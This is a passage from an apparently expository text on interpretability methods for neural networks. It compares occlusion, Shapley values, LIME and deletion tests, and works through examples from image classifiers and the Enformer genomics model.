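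How much redundancy there is also depends on the network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search on 13 networks and found an average of 6.8 to 12.6 sufficient sets per photograph. They then removed patches from each set and counted the partial sets that still kept at least half of the original probability. Four of the networks show the range:

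| Network | Sufficient sets per photograph | Patches per set | Partial sets that keep half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, an older convolutional network | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, a vision transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| LeViT-256, a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

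Networks like LeViT-256 are called *disjunctive* because any one of several small sets of patches is enough for the prediction. *Compositional* networks like Swin-T combine more patches, and losing a few only lowers the confidence. This isn't cooperation in the strict sense, where losing one patch would remove the whole score.

Larger sets have more subsets, which probably explains some of the difference between Swin-T and LeViT-256. Set size can't explain the result for ConvNeXt-T, whose sets were smaller than ResNet50's but had 18 times as many successful partial sets. Further experiments suggested that *normalization*, the way a network rescales its internal values, was the most important design choice.

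Many of the sets probably overlap, so their number overstates the redundancy. The search also replaced the hidden patches with a blurred version of the photograph, so "sufficient" means sufficient when the rest of the photograph is blurred.

Later work uses more flexible shapes than grid squares. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) compared minimal sufficient sets of pixels across 15 networks and found that larger networks tended to have smaller and more spatially separate sets. Kelly and Chockler's *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) presents an algorithm that separates an image into sufficient and necessary parts. It works without access to the network's internals and takes about six seconds per image on a ResNet50. Publishing both kinds of region would prevent the mistake with the collar.

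### Testing stretches of DNA with CREME

CREME applies necessity and sufficiency tests to the same network, then looks for interactions. In *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics*, its developers, Toneyan and Koo (2023), used it on Enformer, a network that takes 393,216 letters of DNA as input and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, including how active a gene is. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, which introduced Enformer, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured gene activity, compared with an estimated 0.94 between repeats of the experiment.

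A cell begins to read a gene at the gene's start site. *Enhancers* are stretches of DNA that raise the gene's activity, and *silencers* lower it. Both can lie tens of thousands of letters from the start site.

The score was Enformer's predicted activity at the start site in one type of human cell. Toneyan and Koo divided the surrounding 200,000 letters into 40 tiles of 5,000 and tested the 39 that don't contain the start site. They removed tiles by dinucleotide shuffling.

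They first shuffled everything except the start-site tile, ten times for each of 4,527 genes. For 152 genes, the predicted activity fell by more than 95% on average, and they classified the surroundings of these genes as *enhancing*. They also selected 40 genes with neutral surroundings and 11 with silencing ones. The enhancing group is only about 3% of the genes, and their predicted activity depends almost entirely on their surroundings, so results for this group may not hold for typical genes.

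The two tests of a single tile each average over ten shuffles:

- **Necessity.** Shuffle one tile, leave the rest of the sequence alone, and divide the drop in activity by the original activity.
- **Sufficiency.** Shuffle the whole sequence and put back the start-site tile. Then put back the tile of interest as well, and divide the increase by the original activity.

Suppose the original activity is 100. If shuffling a tile lowers it to 90, the tile's necessity is 0.1. If the start site alone gives an activity of 4 in shuffled DNA, and adding the tile raises this to 34, the tile's sufficiency is 0.3.

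In enhancing surroundings, only about 1% of the 5,928 tiles reached a sufficiency of 0.3, the cutoff for a weak enhancer. Most tiles probably contain no important enhancer, but Toneyan and Koo found that even necessary tiles were not always sufficient. They conclude that most genes outside neutral surroundings need several enhancers or silencers. In neutral and silencing surroundings, tiles often had larger effects alone than in their original sequence, which suggests that other tiles were counteracting them.

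### Shuffling several tiles

To study combinations, CREME uses a *greedy search*, which makes the best available choice in each round:

1. Shuffle each tile separately, five times, and record the average activity.
2. Choose the tile whose shuffling lowers the activity most, and keep it shuffled.
3. Repeat with the remaining tiles.

In a worked example for one gene, CREME's *Higher-order interaction test* tries 38 candidate tiles in the first round, 37 in the second and 36 in the third. With five shuffles per tile, the three rounds take 555 runs and just under six minutes. Testing every possible set of three tiles would take 42,180 runs.

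For genes with enhancing surroundings, five tiles accounted for more than 80% of the activity on average. Toneyan and Koo then compared the activity after each round with an additive prediction, which subtracts the separate effects that the tiles had in the first round. If the original activity is 1 and only two tiles matter, the three basic patterns are:

| Pattern | After shuffling one tile | Additive prediction for both | Actual activity with both shuffled |
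|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Additivity | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the drops caused by hiding each of two tiles alone from the original score gives a prediction for the score with both hidden. If the tiles are redundant, this prediction is too high because the network can still use one tile when only the other is hidden. If the network needs both tiles together, the prediction is too low because it subtracts the same activity twice.

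In the preprint, 59 of the 152 genes showed redundancy, 28 showed cooperation and 65 were additive. But the actual and additive curves were similar when averaged over all 152 genes. Redundancy and cooperation push the curve in opposite directions, so the average can look additive even if many individual genes are not.

The exact split depends on a cutoff that Toneyan and Koo call arbitrary. They counted a gene as redundant or cooperative only if the mean squared gap between the two curves was above 0.3. The square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so a gene could count as additive even if the prediction was typically off by half the original activity. A lower cutoff would move some of the 65 genes into the other groups.

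"Cooperative" is also a broad label. Suppose shuffling either of two tiles cuts the activity to a fifth, and shuffling both cuts it to a fifth of a fifth, or 0.04. The additive prediction is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is below 0.04 and so looks like cooperation, even though each tile has the same proportional effect whether or not the other is shuffled.

The greedy search can also miss strong redundancy if it stops after a few rounds. Two perfectly redundant enhancers each have an effect of 0 in the first round, so the search will choose any tile with a visible effect before either of them. The effect of one enhancer appears only after the search has shuffled the other.

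These results describe Enformer, and Toneyan and Koo treat any implications for real cells as hypotheses to test in the laboratory. They also warn that the shuffled sequences may fall outside the distribution Enformer was trained on. The journal version, *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024), extends the analysis to smaller functional elements inside the tiles.

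### Hiding many regions at once

Another approach is to hide many different combinations of regions and give each region some kind of average. The best-known average is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For two regions, the value of A is

$$\phi_A = \frac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \frac{1}{2}\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

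The first bracket is A's sufficiency and the second is its necessity. When the regions are redundant, A gets ½(1) + ½(0) = ½. When they cooperate, A gets ½(0) + ½(1) = ½. By symmetry, B also gets ½ in both networks.

With $d$ regions, the formula becomes

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of regions in $S$. This is equivalent to uncovering the regions in a random order, recording how much the score changes when region $i$ appears, and averaging over all possible orders. Occlusion measures only the case in which region $i$ comes last, which has a weight of $1/d$. With 196 patches, that is about 0.5% of the total weight.

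RISE (the average score when a region is visible) and LIME (a linear fit) combine the scores differently. If all four combinations of A and B are equally common, the methods give these values to each region:

| Method | Redundancy | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (necessity) | 0 | 1 |
| Keeping one region (sufficiency) | 1 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | ½ |
| LIME with equal weights and no penalty | ½ | ½ |
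| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

RISE gives a region that the network ignores the average score over all masks, not 0. In this example, that average is ¾ with redundancy and ¼ with cooperation. Only the differences between regions are informative.

LIME's result depends on how much weight each mask gets. Covert and colleagues show that LIME reproduces Shapley values with suitable weights, and occlusion when it uses only masks that hide at most one region. Its usual weights produce neither result. Two people using LIME with different weights may therefore be measuring different things.

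### What averaging gains and hides

Shapley values fix the most obvious problem with occlusion, that redundant evidence can disappear from the map. In the photograph with the collar, the face and the coat each get 0.4 and the collar gets 0.2. These values add up, as Shapley values always do, to the difference in the network's output between the visible and the fully covered photograph.

But averaging also gives each region a Shapley value of ½ whether the network needs both regions or just either one. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) works through the redundant case with two identical models instead of two regions. Each model gets ½ even though the other could replace it, so the paper concludes that Shapley values can't detect redundancy. You can't tell from a value of ½ whether covering region A with mud would leave the score unchanged or reduce it to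 0.

For two regions, subtracting sufficiency from necessity is more informative than averaging them:

$$\text{Nec}_A - \text{Suf}_A = v(AB) - v(B) - v(A) + v(\emptyset) = \Delta_{AB}$$

The difference equals the interaction, so publishing both values lets readers calculate the average and see whether the regions duplicate or depend on each other.

With more regions, a single average combines many more situations. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that a region with a high average may be redundant with another one, while a different region may matter only in a particular combination. *MinShap* (2026) describes a similar problem in choosing features for prediction, where a feature that adds nothing to the others can still have a positive Shapley value. (That kind of redundancy comes from the data and not from a fixed network.)

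LIME's linear fit gives a partial warning. With equal weights, the best fits for the two networks are

$$\text{redundancy: } \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}B \qquad\qquad \text{cooperation: } -\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}B$$

where A and B are 1 if visible and 0 if covered. Each fit is wrong by ¼ on all four combinations, and $R^2$ is 0.67 in both cases. A poor fit can therefore reveal that regions interact, but not how. In this small example, the sign of the constant distinguishes the two cases, but LIME maps usually show only the weights of the regions.

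The other drawback is computation time. Exact Shapley values for a 7 × 7 grid require about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ combinations of regions, so researchers estimate them from random samples. One example in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) used 50,000 samples for a photograph with 247 regions. At roughly an hour per 1,000 samples, that takes about 50 hours, although the method also computes more detailed quantities than ordinary Shapley values. *ShapBPT* (2026) reduces the computation by grouping pixels into a hierarchy and calculating an approximation known as the Owen value.

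These methods also need the network to give meaningful outputs when much of the image is missing. In a random order, half the other regions are covered on average when a region's effect is measured, which is enough to cause missingness bias in an ordinary ResNet-50. Shapley values therefore capture more of the interactions between regions than occlusion does, but they may also include more of the effect of the fill itself.

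### Is occlusion an unbiased Shapley estimate?

Sarpong and Commey call occlusion a "single-coalition Shapley estimate", where a coalition is a set of visible regions. They say that if the features outside the patch are independent of those inside it, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions.

The redundant network is a counterexample. Suppose that A and B each contain evidence for a dog in half of all photographs, independently of each other. If both contain evidence in a given photograph, and the fill removes it from any region it covers, occlusion gives A a value of 0, but A's Shapley value is ½. The calculation involves no randomness, so repeating it won't change either value.

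The claim also fails with random fills. Replacement content taken from other photographs contains evidence half the time, so the average score is ¾ when both regions are replaced and 1 when at least one is kept. The Shapley value of A is ½(1 − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = ⅛, but occlusion still gives 0.

Sarpong and Commey's own running example also contradicts the claim. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1 and a fill value of 0, they calculate a Shapley value of ½ for each input. Occlusion gives each input a value of 1, because setting either one to 0 removes the whole output. These values are the same whether or not the inputs are independent in the data.

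If regions are independent, marginal and conditional replacement give the same scores, as Sarpong and Commey correctly state elsewhere in their survey. Occlusion with fills drawn at random from the dataset would then give an unbiased estimate of conditional *necessity*, which is only one term in the Shapley average.

A region's occlusion score equals its Shapley value if the region contributes the same amount whatever else is visible. This condition is on the function rather than the data. The additive networks in earlier sections satisfy it, but redundancy and cooperation between regions violate it. When it is violated, the two values are equal only if the differences in the region's contribution happen to cancel.

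A single measurement can be an unbiased Shapley estimate if the coalition is random. With two regions, a researcher could toss a coin and measure A's sufficiency on heads and its necessity on tails. In the redundant network, heads would give 1 and tails would give 0, for an expected value of ½. The average of 100 tosses would have a standard error of 0.05. Occlusion always makes the tails measurement, so its average stays at 0.

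## What a map can show about causes

The networks that predict bright patches in the brain's white matter from neck scans become much less confident when a square covers the carotid arteries. Suppose that for one patient the predicted probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3. A researcher could make any of five claims on this basis, each needing more than the one before:

1. Covering this part of this scan lowered the output by 0.5.
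2. The drop came from losing the picture of the arteries.
3. The network relies on the arteries when it processes ordinary scans.
4. It does so for patients in general, and so do networks retrained in the same way.
5. The condition of the arteries causes the bright patches.

The experiment itself establishes the first claim. A trained network is a fixed function and only the square differs between the two runs, so the square must have caused the change in the output. The later claims each need an extra premise:

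| Claim | Extra premise | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The fill has little effect of its own | Black squares push the network toward another class |
| 3 | The response to the altered scan reflects how the network handles ordinary ones | The network only checks that an artery is present |
| 4 | The scans and training runs are typical | Another network gets the same information from elsewhere |
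| 5 | The inputs include the direct causes of the outcome and none of its effects | The region shows a symptom |

### From one scan to many networks

The second claim fails when missingness bias, which Jain and colleagues measured with blacked-out patches, accounts for the drop.

The third can fail even if the fill adds nothing. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.8 whenever it detects an artery, whatever the artery's width or shape, and 0.3 when it detects none. Removing the artery causes the drop, but every ordinary neck scan contains arteries, so their presence does not affect which patients get high predictions. Replacing the artery with another patient's would reveal this, because the output would stay at 0.8, although such a swap can force the network to extrapolate. More generally, a network may respond differently to recognizably perturbed inputs, so a map can misrepresent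 what the network uses.

The fourth claim needs more scans and more training runs. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example much like the two thermometers, in which the data can't determine how much each input matters.

Retraining from new random starting weights shows whether reliance on a region is an accident of one run, but a few runs are weak evidence. If only half of all training runs produced networks that rely on the arteries, three runs would all produce such networks 12.5% of the time, and ten runs would do so about 0.1% of the time.

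### An input that matters but predicts nothing

A network can depend on an input that is unrelated to the outcome. Let the outcome $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $d$ be a disturbance that is also 1 or −1, independently of $y$. One instrument records $x_1 = y + d$, and another records only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ cancels the disturbance and is always right. (*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same construction.)

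| $y$ | $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Shuffling $x_2$ gives an example the wrong disturbance half the time. The output is then off by 2 and the squared error is 4, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2. For any disturbance $d$, the earlier formula for perfect linear models gives $x_2$ an importance of $2\,\text{Var}(d)$.

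The importance of $x_1$ is $2\,\text{Var}(y) + 2\,\text{Var}(d)$, which is 4 in this example. So $x_2$ is half as important as $x_1$, although $x_2$ alone predicts $y$ no better than chance. If the disturbance had 100 times the variance of $y$, the importance of $x_2$ would be 99% of $x_1$'s.

An input like $x_2$ is a *suppressor*, which improves predictions by helping to remove noise from another input. When $x_1$ is 0, for instance, $y$ could be 1 or −1, and only $x_2$ distinguishes the two cases. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a suppressor in causal terms as an input connected to the outcome through a *collider*, a variable that two others influence. Here, the collider is $x_1$.

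Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high. They suggest that lighting and weather could play a similar role in photographs.

The best-known theoretical analysis of such cases is by Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Their version is noisier. The outcome is again 1 or −1, but $x_1$ is the outcome plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s_1$, and $x_2$ is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$. The two noises have correlation $c$. For the best linear classifier, scaled so that its squared weights add up to 1, the permutation importances are

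$$\text{PI}_2 = 2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2 \qquad\quad \text{PI}_1 = 2\alpha + \text{PI}_2 \qquad\quad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the values are 1.91 for $x_1$ and 0.51 for $x_2$. The importance of $x_2$ disappears only if the noises are uncorrelated.

Shuffling at least ranks the informative input first in this model. The classifier's weights, which are also its gradients, may not rank it first. Wilming and colleagues point out that the weight of the suppressor, $x_2$, can be more than twice as large as that of the informative input. LIME, integrated gradients and the usual forms of SHAP also assign importance to $x_2$.

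The methods that gave $x_2$ exactly zero all use statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them measures the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the table above, that covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. It takes little computation, so it is an easy check to run alongside a map.

Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it is associated with the outcome by itself. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. The two coins together determine the outcome, but each alone is independent of it, so the rule would count neither as important and the covariance check would miss both. *cc-Shapley* also objects that measures of one variable at a time miss interactions. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only a linear problem, and that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the outcome.

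### Does the model use it?

One reply is that the model does use $x_2$, since $x_2$ is in the formula and changing it changes the output. This fits the position of Janzing and colleagues, who treat changing an input as an intervention on the algorithm, not on the world. On this view, the importance of $x_2$ is correct and, as with the thermometers, indicates what happens if an instrument breaks.

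Haufe and colleagues argue that such examples make it unclear what "using a feature" means, because the model's output is statistically independent of $x_2$. In the table, the output is 1 in both rows with $y = 1$, whatever the disturbance.

The two sides mean different changes. In the second row, $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = -1$ and the output is 1. If the disturbance itself changes from −1 to 1, both instruments register it, the inputs become those of the first row, and the output stays at 1. If only the recorded number $x_2$ changes, the output flips to −1. Shuffling and occlusion change only the recorded numbers, so they correctly describe how the output depends on each number, but not what would happen if what that number measures changed.

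An audit of a hiring model may find that a protected attribute, such as sex, has high importance. This may be because the attribute predicts who gets hired, but Haufe and colleagues point out that the model might instead be subtracting the attribute's influence from other inputs, which would make its output less dependent on that attribute. An importance value can't distinguish these cases, and a developer who removed the attribute in the second case could make the model less fair.

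Watermarks in photographs raise the same problem. According to *Feature salience* (2026), a watermark that acts purely as a suppressor could get high importance without being a shortcut to the answer. A model that has learned to cancel a disturbance also needn't fail when the disturbance is gone, because $x_1 - x_2$ still equals $y$ when $d = 0$ everywhere.

Retraining doesn't help identify suppressors. In the example, $x_1 - x_2$ is the only linear model without errors, so $x_2$ would have the same importance after every successful training run of a linear model.

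### From the network to the world

The other input, $x_1$, has the highest importance in the example, but it doesn't cause the outcome either. It is a reading that $y$ influences, so changing the reading would not change $y$. Similarly, a symptom can be an excellent predictor of a disease, but treating the symptom need not affect the disease.

When does a change in a model's output reveal a cause in the world? Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, studied models with yes-or-no inputs. They switched one input on and off, left the others alone, and averaged the change in the predicted probability. They give conditions under which this average is non-zero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome:

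- None of the inputs is an effect of the outcome.
- The inputs include every direct cause of the outcome.
- The model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.
- Every independence in the data reflects the causal structure, not effects that happen to cancel.

The two-coin outcome violates the last condition. Turning the first coin to heads raises the outcome if the second coin shows tails and lowers it if the second shows heads, so the average effect is 0 even though the first coin is a cause of the outcome.

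The second condition is the hardest to meet. Cheng and colleagues use the example of ice cream sales, which can predict drownings without causing them. If the data include the number of swimmers, an ideal model could ignore ice cream sales. If they don't, ice cream sales serve as a proxy for the missing cause and are rated important.

A neck scan doesn't directly record a patient's blood pressure. If high blood pressure damages both the arteries and the brain, a network could rely on the arteries even if the arteries did the brain no harm. Doctors may have good reasons to believe that diseased arteries contribute to the bright patches, but an importance map adds very little to those reasons.

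Photographs labeled by people are a more favorable case. Cheng and colleagues suggest treating the image as the cause of the label, since people look at the picture before they name it. A map might then help show what led people to write "dog". This still requires a very accurate model, and the map would be evidence about how people label images rather than about the animal itself.

Random assignment gives a much firmer basis for causal claims. Raskutti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, a randomly assigned treatment is associated with the outcome if and only if it affects the outcome.

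An input with low importance can still be a cause. Suppose a drug works only by lowering blood pressure, and a model receives both the dose and the later blood pressure. The dose adds no information beyond the blood pressure, so a perfect model can ignore it, in which case the dose would have an importance of 0 even though the drug works.

### Enhancers that a network mostly ignored

Imperfect models can also give low importance to strong causes. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, checked Enformer, the network in the CREME study, against laboratory experiments. Researchers had suppressed individual enhancers in living cells and measured how much a gene's activity changed. Karollus and colleagues shuffled the same stretches of DNA in Enformer's input 25 times each and averaged the change in predicted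 activity.

For the 522 experimentally confirmed enhancers, the median measured effect was about 20%, compared with about 4% in Enformer. The gap was especially large for distant enhancers, because the effects in Enformer shrank roughly in inverse proportion to distance and the measured effects did not. Among 385 genes with a confirmed enhancer, about 60% had no tested stretch that changed Enformer's prediction by more than 10%.

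A separate test removed distant DNA from the input. The outer two-thirds of Enformer's input accounted for only about 1% of the variation the network explained, although this part contains about a quarter of the confirmed enhancers.

The comparison is imperfect because experiments detect large effects more easily, so confirmed enhancers are probably stronger than average, and because suppressing DNA in a cell is not the same as shuffling its letters. These differences are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. Karollus and colleagues suggest that Enformer had trouble learning which distant stretches of DNA matter, because real enhancers become much rarer with distance from the gene while stretches that resemble them do not.

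Enformer did much better on promoters, the DNA around a gene's start site. Its predictions for short promoter sequences correlated with laboratory measurements at 0.68.

The same map can be more trustworthy in some places than in others. A high value near the start site is a reasonable lead for an experiment, but a low value 50,000 letters away is almost no evidence about the cell, because confirmed enhancers at that distance usually get low values too. Enformer did give them somewhat larger effects than other candidates, so the ranking has some value. The map may still be right about Enformer itself. The study covers networks available by early 2023, and newer ones need their own comparison with experiments.

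### Evidence from what is absent

A low value can also mislead readers about the network itself. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study neurons whose activity rises because something is absent from the picture. They trained a small network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The "no green" output had positive connections to red and blue pixels and negative ones to green pixels.

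To see why occlusion misses this, take a simplified version:

$$\text{"no green" logit} = 0.3 \times (\text{red and blue pixels}) - 5 \times (\text{green pixels})$$

An image with ten red or blue pixels and no green ones has a logit of 3. Blacking out one of the colored pixels lowers the logit by 0.3, and blacking out the background doesn't change it, so the map shows ten weak spots. The absence of green matters more, since painting one background pixel green would lower the logit to −2. The map can't show this because the absence has no location and blacking out pixels never adds green.

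Hesse and colleagues recommend also making maps for a class on images from other classes. For example, in an image with ten red or blue pixels and one green pixel, covering the green pixel raises the "no green" logit from −2 to 3, so the green pixel gets an importance of −5 for that class. They also search for the image patches that lower a neuron's activity most.

They then tested networks trained on ImageNet. For each neuron or channel in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48 × 48 patch into a random corner, and recorded the average activity:

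| Pasted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One that gives the neuron low activity | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The random patches serve as a control, because any pasted square might disturb the network. In VGG19 they lowered the activity by 0.30, compared with 2.04 for the selected patches, so the presence of a patch alone explains only a small part of the effect. The evidence is weaker for the vision transformer, where random patches produced 40% of the drop that selected patches did.

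In the examples shown, the absent content often came from a similar class. A channel that responded to one breed of dog became less active when the image contained features of another breed. This makes sense because ruling out alternatives helps most when classes look alike.

A network can also be biased by the absence of a feature, which can be easy to miss. In a collection of skin photographs, harmless lesions often appear next to colorful patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated the problem by adding such a patch to every harmless training image and to no malignant one. A standard remedy penalizes the network during training if the patch is important for the "harmless" output. The resulting network averaged 77% accuracy on images without patches, but it classified only 17% of malignant images correctly when they contained the patch. It had apparently learned to treat the absence of a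 patch as evidence of cancer.

Penalizing the patch's importance for the "malignant" output as well raised this figure to 43%, but the network still misclassified most malignant lesions that had a patch next to them.

### Controls and planted features

Occlusion can use the same kind of control as the pasted patches. Suppose covering a tumor lowers a logit by 2.0, while covering equal-sized windows at 20 random places in healthy tissue lowers it by 0.5 on average and never by more than 0.9. The excess of 1.5 is a better estimate of the effect of losing the tumor than the full 2.0. If the tumor's window were no different from the others, it would produce the largest of the 21 drops only about 5% of the time. This supports the second claim if the fill disturbs the network about equally in both places, so the controls should match the tumor's window in brightness and texture as well as size.

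Repeating the map with several fills tests the same premise. If a region appears important with only one fill, that fill itself might have caused the effect, or the other fills may have left some of the evidence in place. Neither check adds much support for claims 3 to 5.

*Planted features* test whether a method can find a feature that the network is known to use. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) changes some of the labels, which limits how accurate a network can be using only the original image content, and adds a feature that helps predict the changed labels. If the original content allows at most 60% accuracy and the network reaches 95%, the network must be using the planted feature, and a method that gives that feature no importance has failed.

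Success is harder to interpret, because a method that highlights anything conspicuous would also highlight a bright planted mark. Haufe and colleagues describe a controlled study in which explanation methods favored certain image features whether those features were informative, irrelevant or absent during training. A better test would add a second mark, equally conspicuous but unrelated to the label, and check that the method ranks it lower. Even then, the result applies to a network trained for the test, so it supports the method in general more than any particular map.

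A planted effect can also show why a map shouldn't have to match human expectations. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, changed a linear classifier of handwritten digits so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to every class score. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51% because the order of the classes didn't change. A popular test of explanations checks whether the most important pixel lies inside the box around the digit. The exact contributions of the pixels passed this test for every image before the change and failed it for every image afterward, although they were a correct explanation both times.

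### Why a deletion test can agree with a wrong map

The most common check is the *deletion test*, which covers the highest-ranked regions first. A fast fall in the score is meant to show that the map found the right regions, but much of that result is guaranteed if the test uses the same fill as the map.

In the earlier dog photograph, black squares made the map rank the grass above the ear, although the grass contributed nothing. A deletion test with black squares starts with the grass, and the logit falls from 5.0 to 3.2. Starting with the ear would have lowered the logit only to 3.4, so the test favors the wrong ranking.

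The first step of such a test simply repeats a measurement from the map. If the effects of the windows add up, the later steps do too. After the test has covered the $k$ highest-ranked windows, the score is

$$f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} I(W_j)$$

and no other order can give a lower score at any step. The map gets a perfect result however much the fill contributed. If the effects don't add up, the later steps do provide some new information, for example about redundancy, but all of it still depends on the same fill. Deletion tests don't expose suppressors either. Haufe and colleagues note that removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so a method that gives it high importance will look faithful.

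A ranking that contains no information can also do well on this test. Wang and Wang found that, on VGG-16, covering random pixels initially lowered the score faster than covering the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Random pixels are scattered across the picture, while Grad-CAM selects connected regions. Covering a random subset of Grad-CAM's highest-ranked pixels lowered the score faster than either approach, which suggests that scattering and content both mattered.

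Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, try to fix this by training the network on images with random pixels and squares set to zero, the same fill as in the test. They measure how far apart two curves are: one from covering the least important pixels first, and one from covering the most important first. On a network that recognizes food, they tested maps that multiply each pixel's gradient by its value:

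| | Ordinary training | Training with covered images |
|---|---|---|
| Map that keeps the signs | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Map that ignores the signs | 15.5 | 24.8 |

Retraining reversed the ranking. The new network is probably less sensitive to the artifacts of covering, but the test may still favor the first map, because multiplying a gradient by the pixel's value estimates the effect of setting that pixel to zero, which is what the test does. The retrained network is also a different network, with an accuracy of 81.5% instead of 83.5%.

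Changing only the fill can also reverse a ranking. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods on handwritten digits, where a lower score is better:

| Method | Test with random noise | Test with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP (passes the score backward through the layers) | 25.19 | 19.31 |

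LRP ranks last when the fill is noise and first when it is blurring. Both fills are common, so a researcher who favored LRP could choose blurring without raising suspicion. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods across many settings. This makes manipulation harder, but it can't remove an error that all the settings share.

A more independent test of a map has to remove content in a way that doesn't share the original fill's weaknesses. If the network in the dog example were a vision transformer, dropping tokens would show that the map ranked the grass and the ear in the wrong order. A dark gray square probably wouldn't show this, because it would stand out against the bright grass as the black square did.
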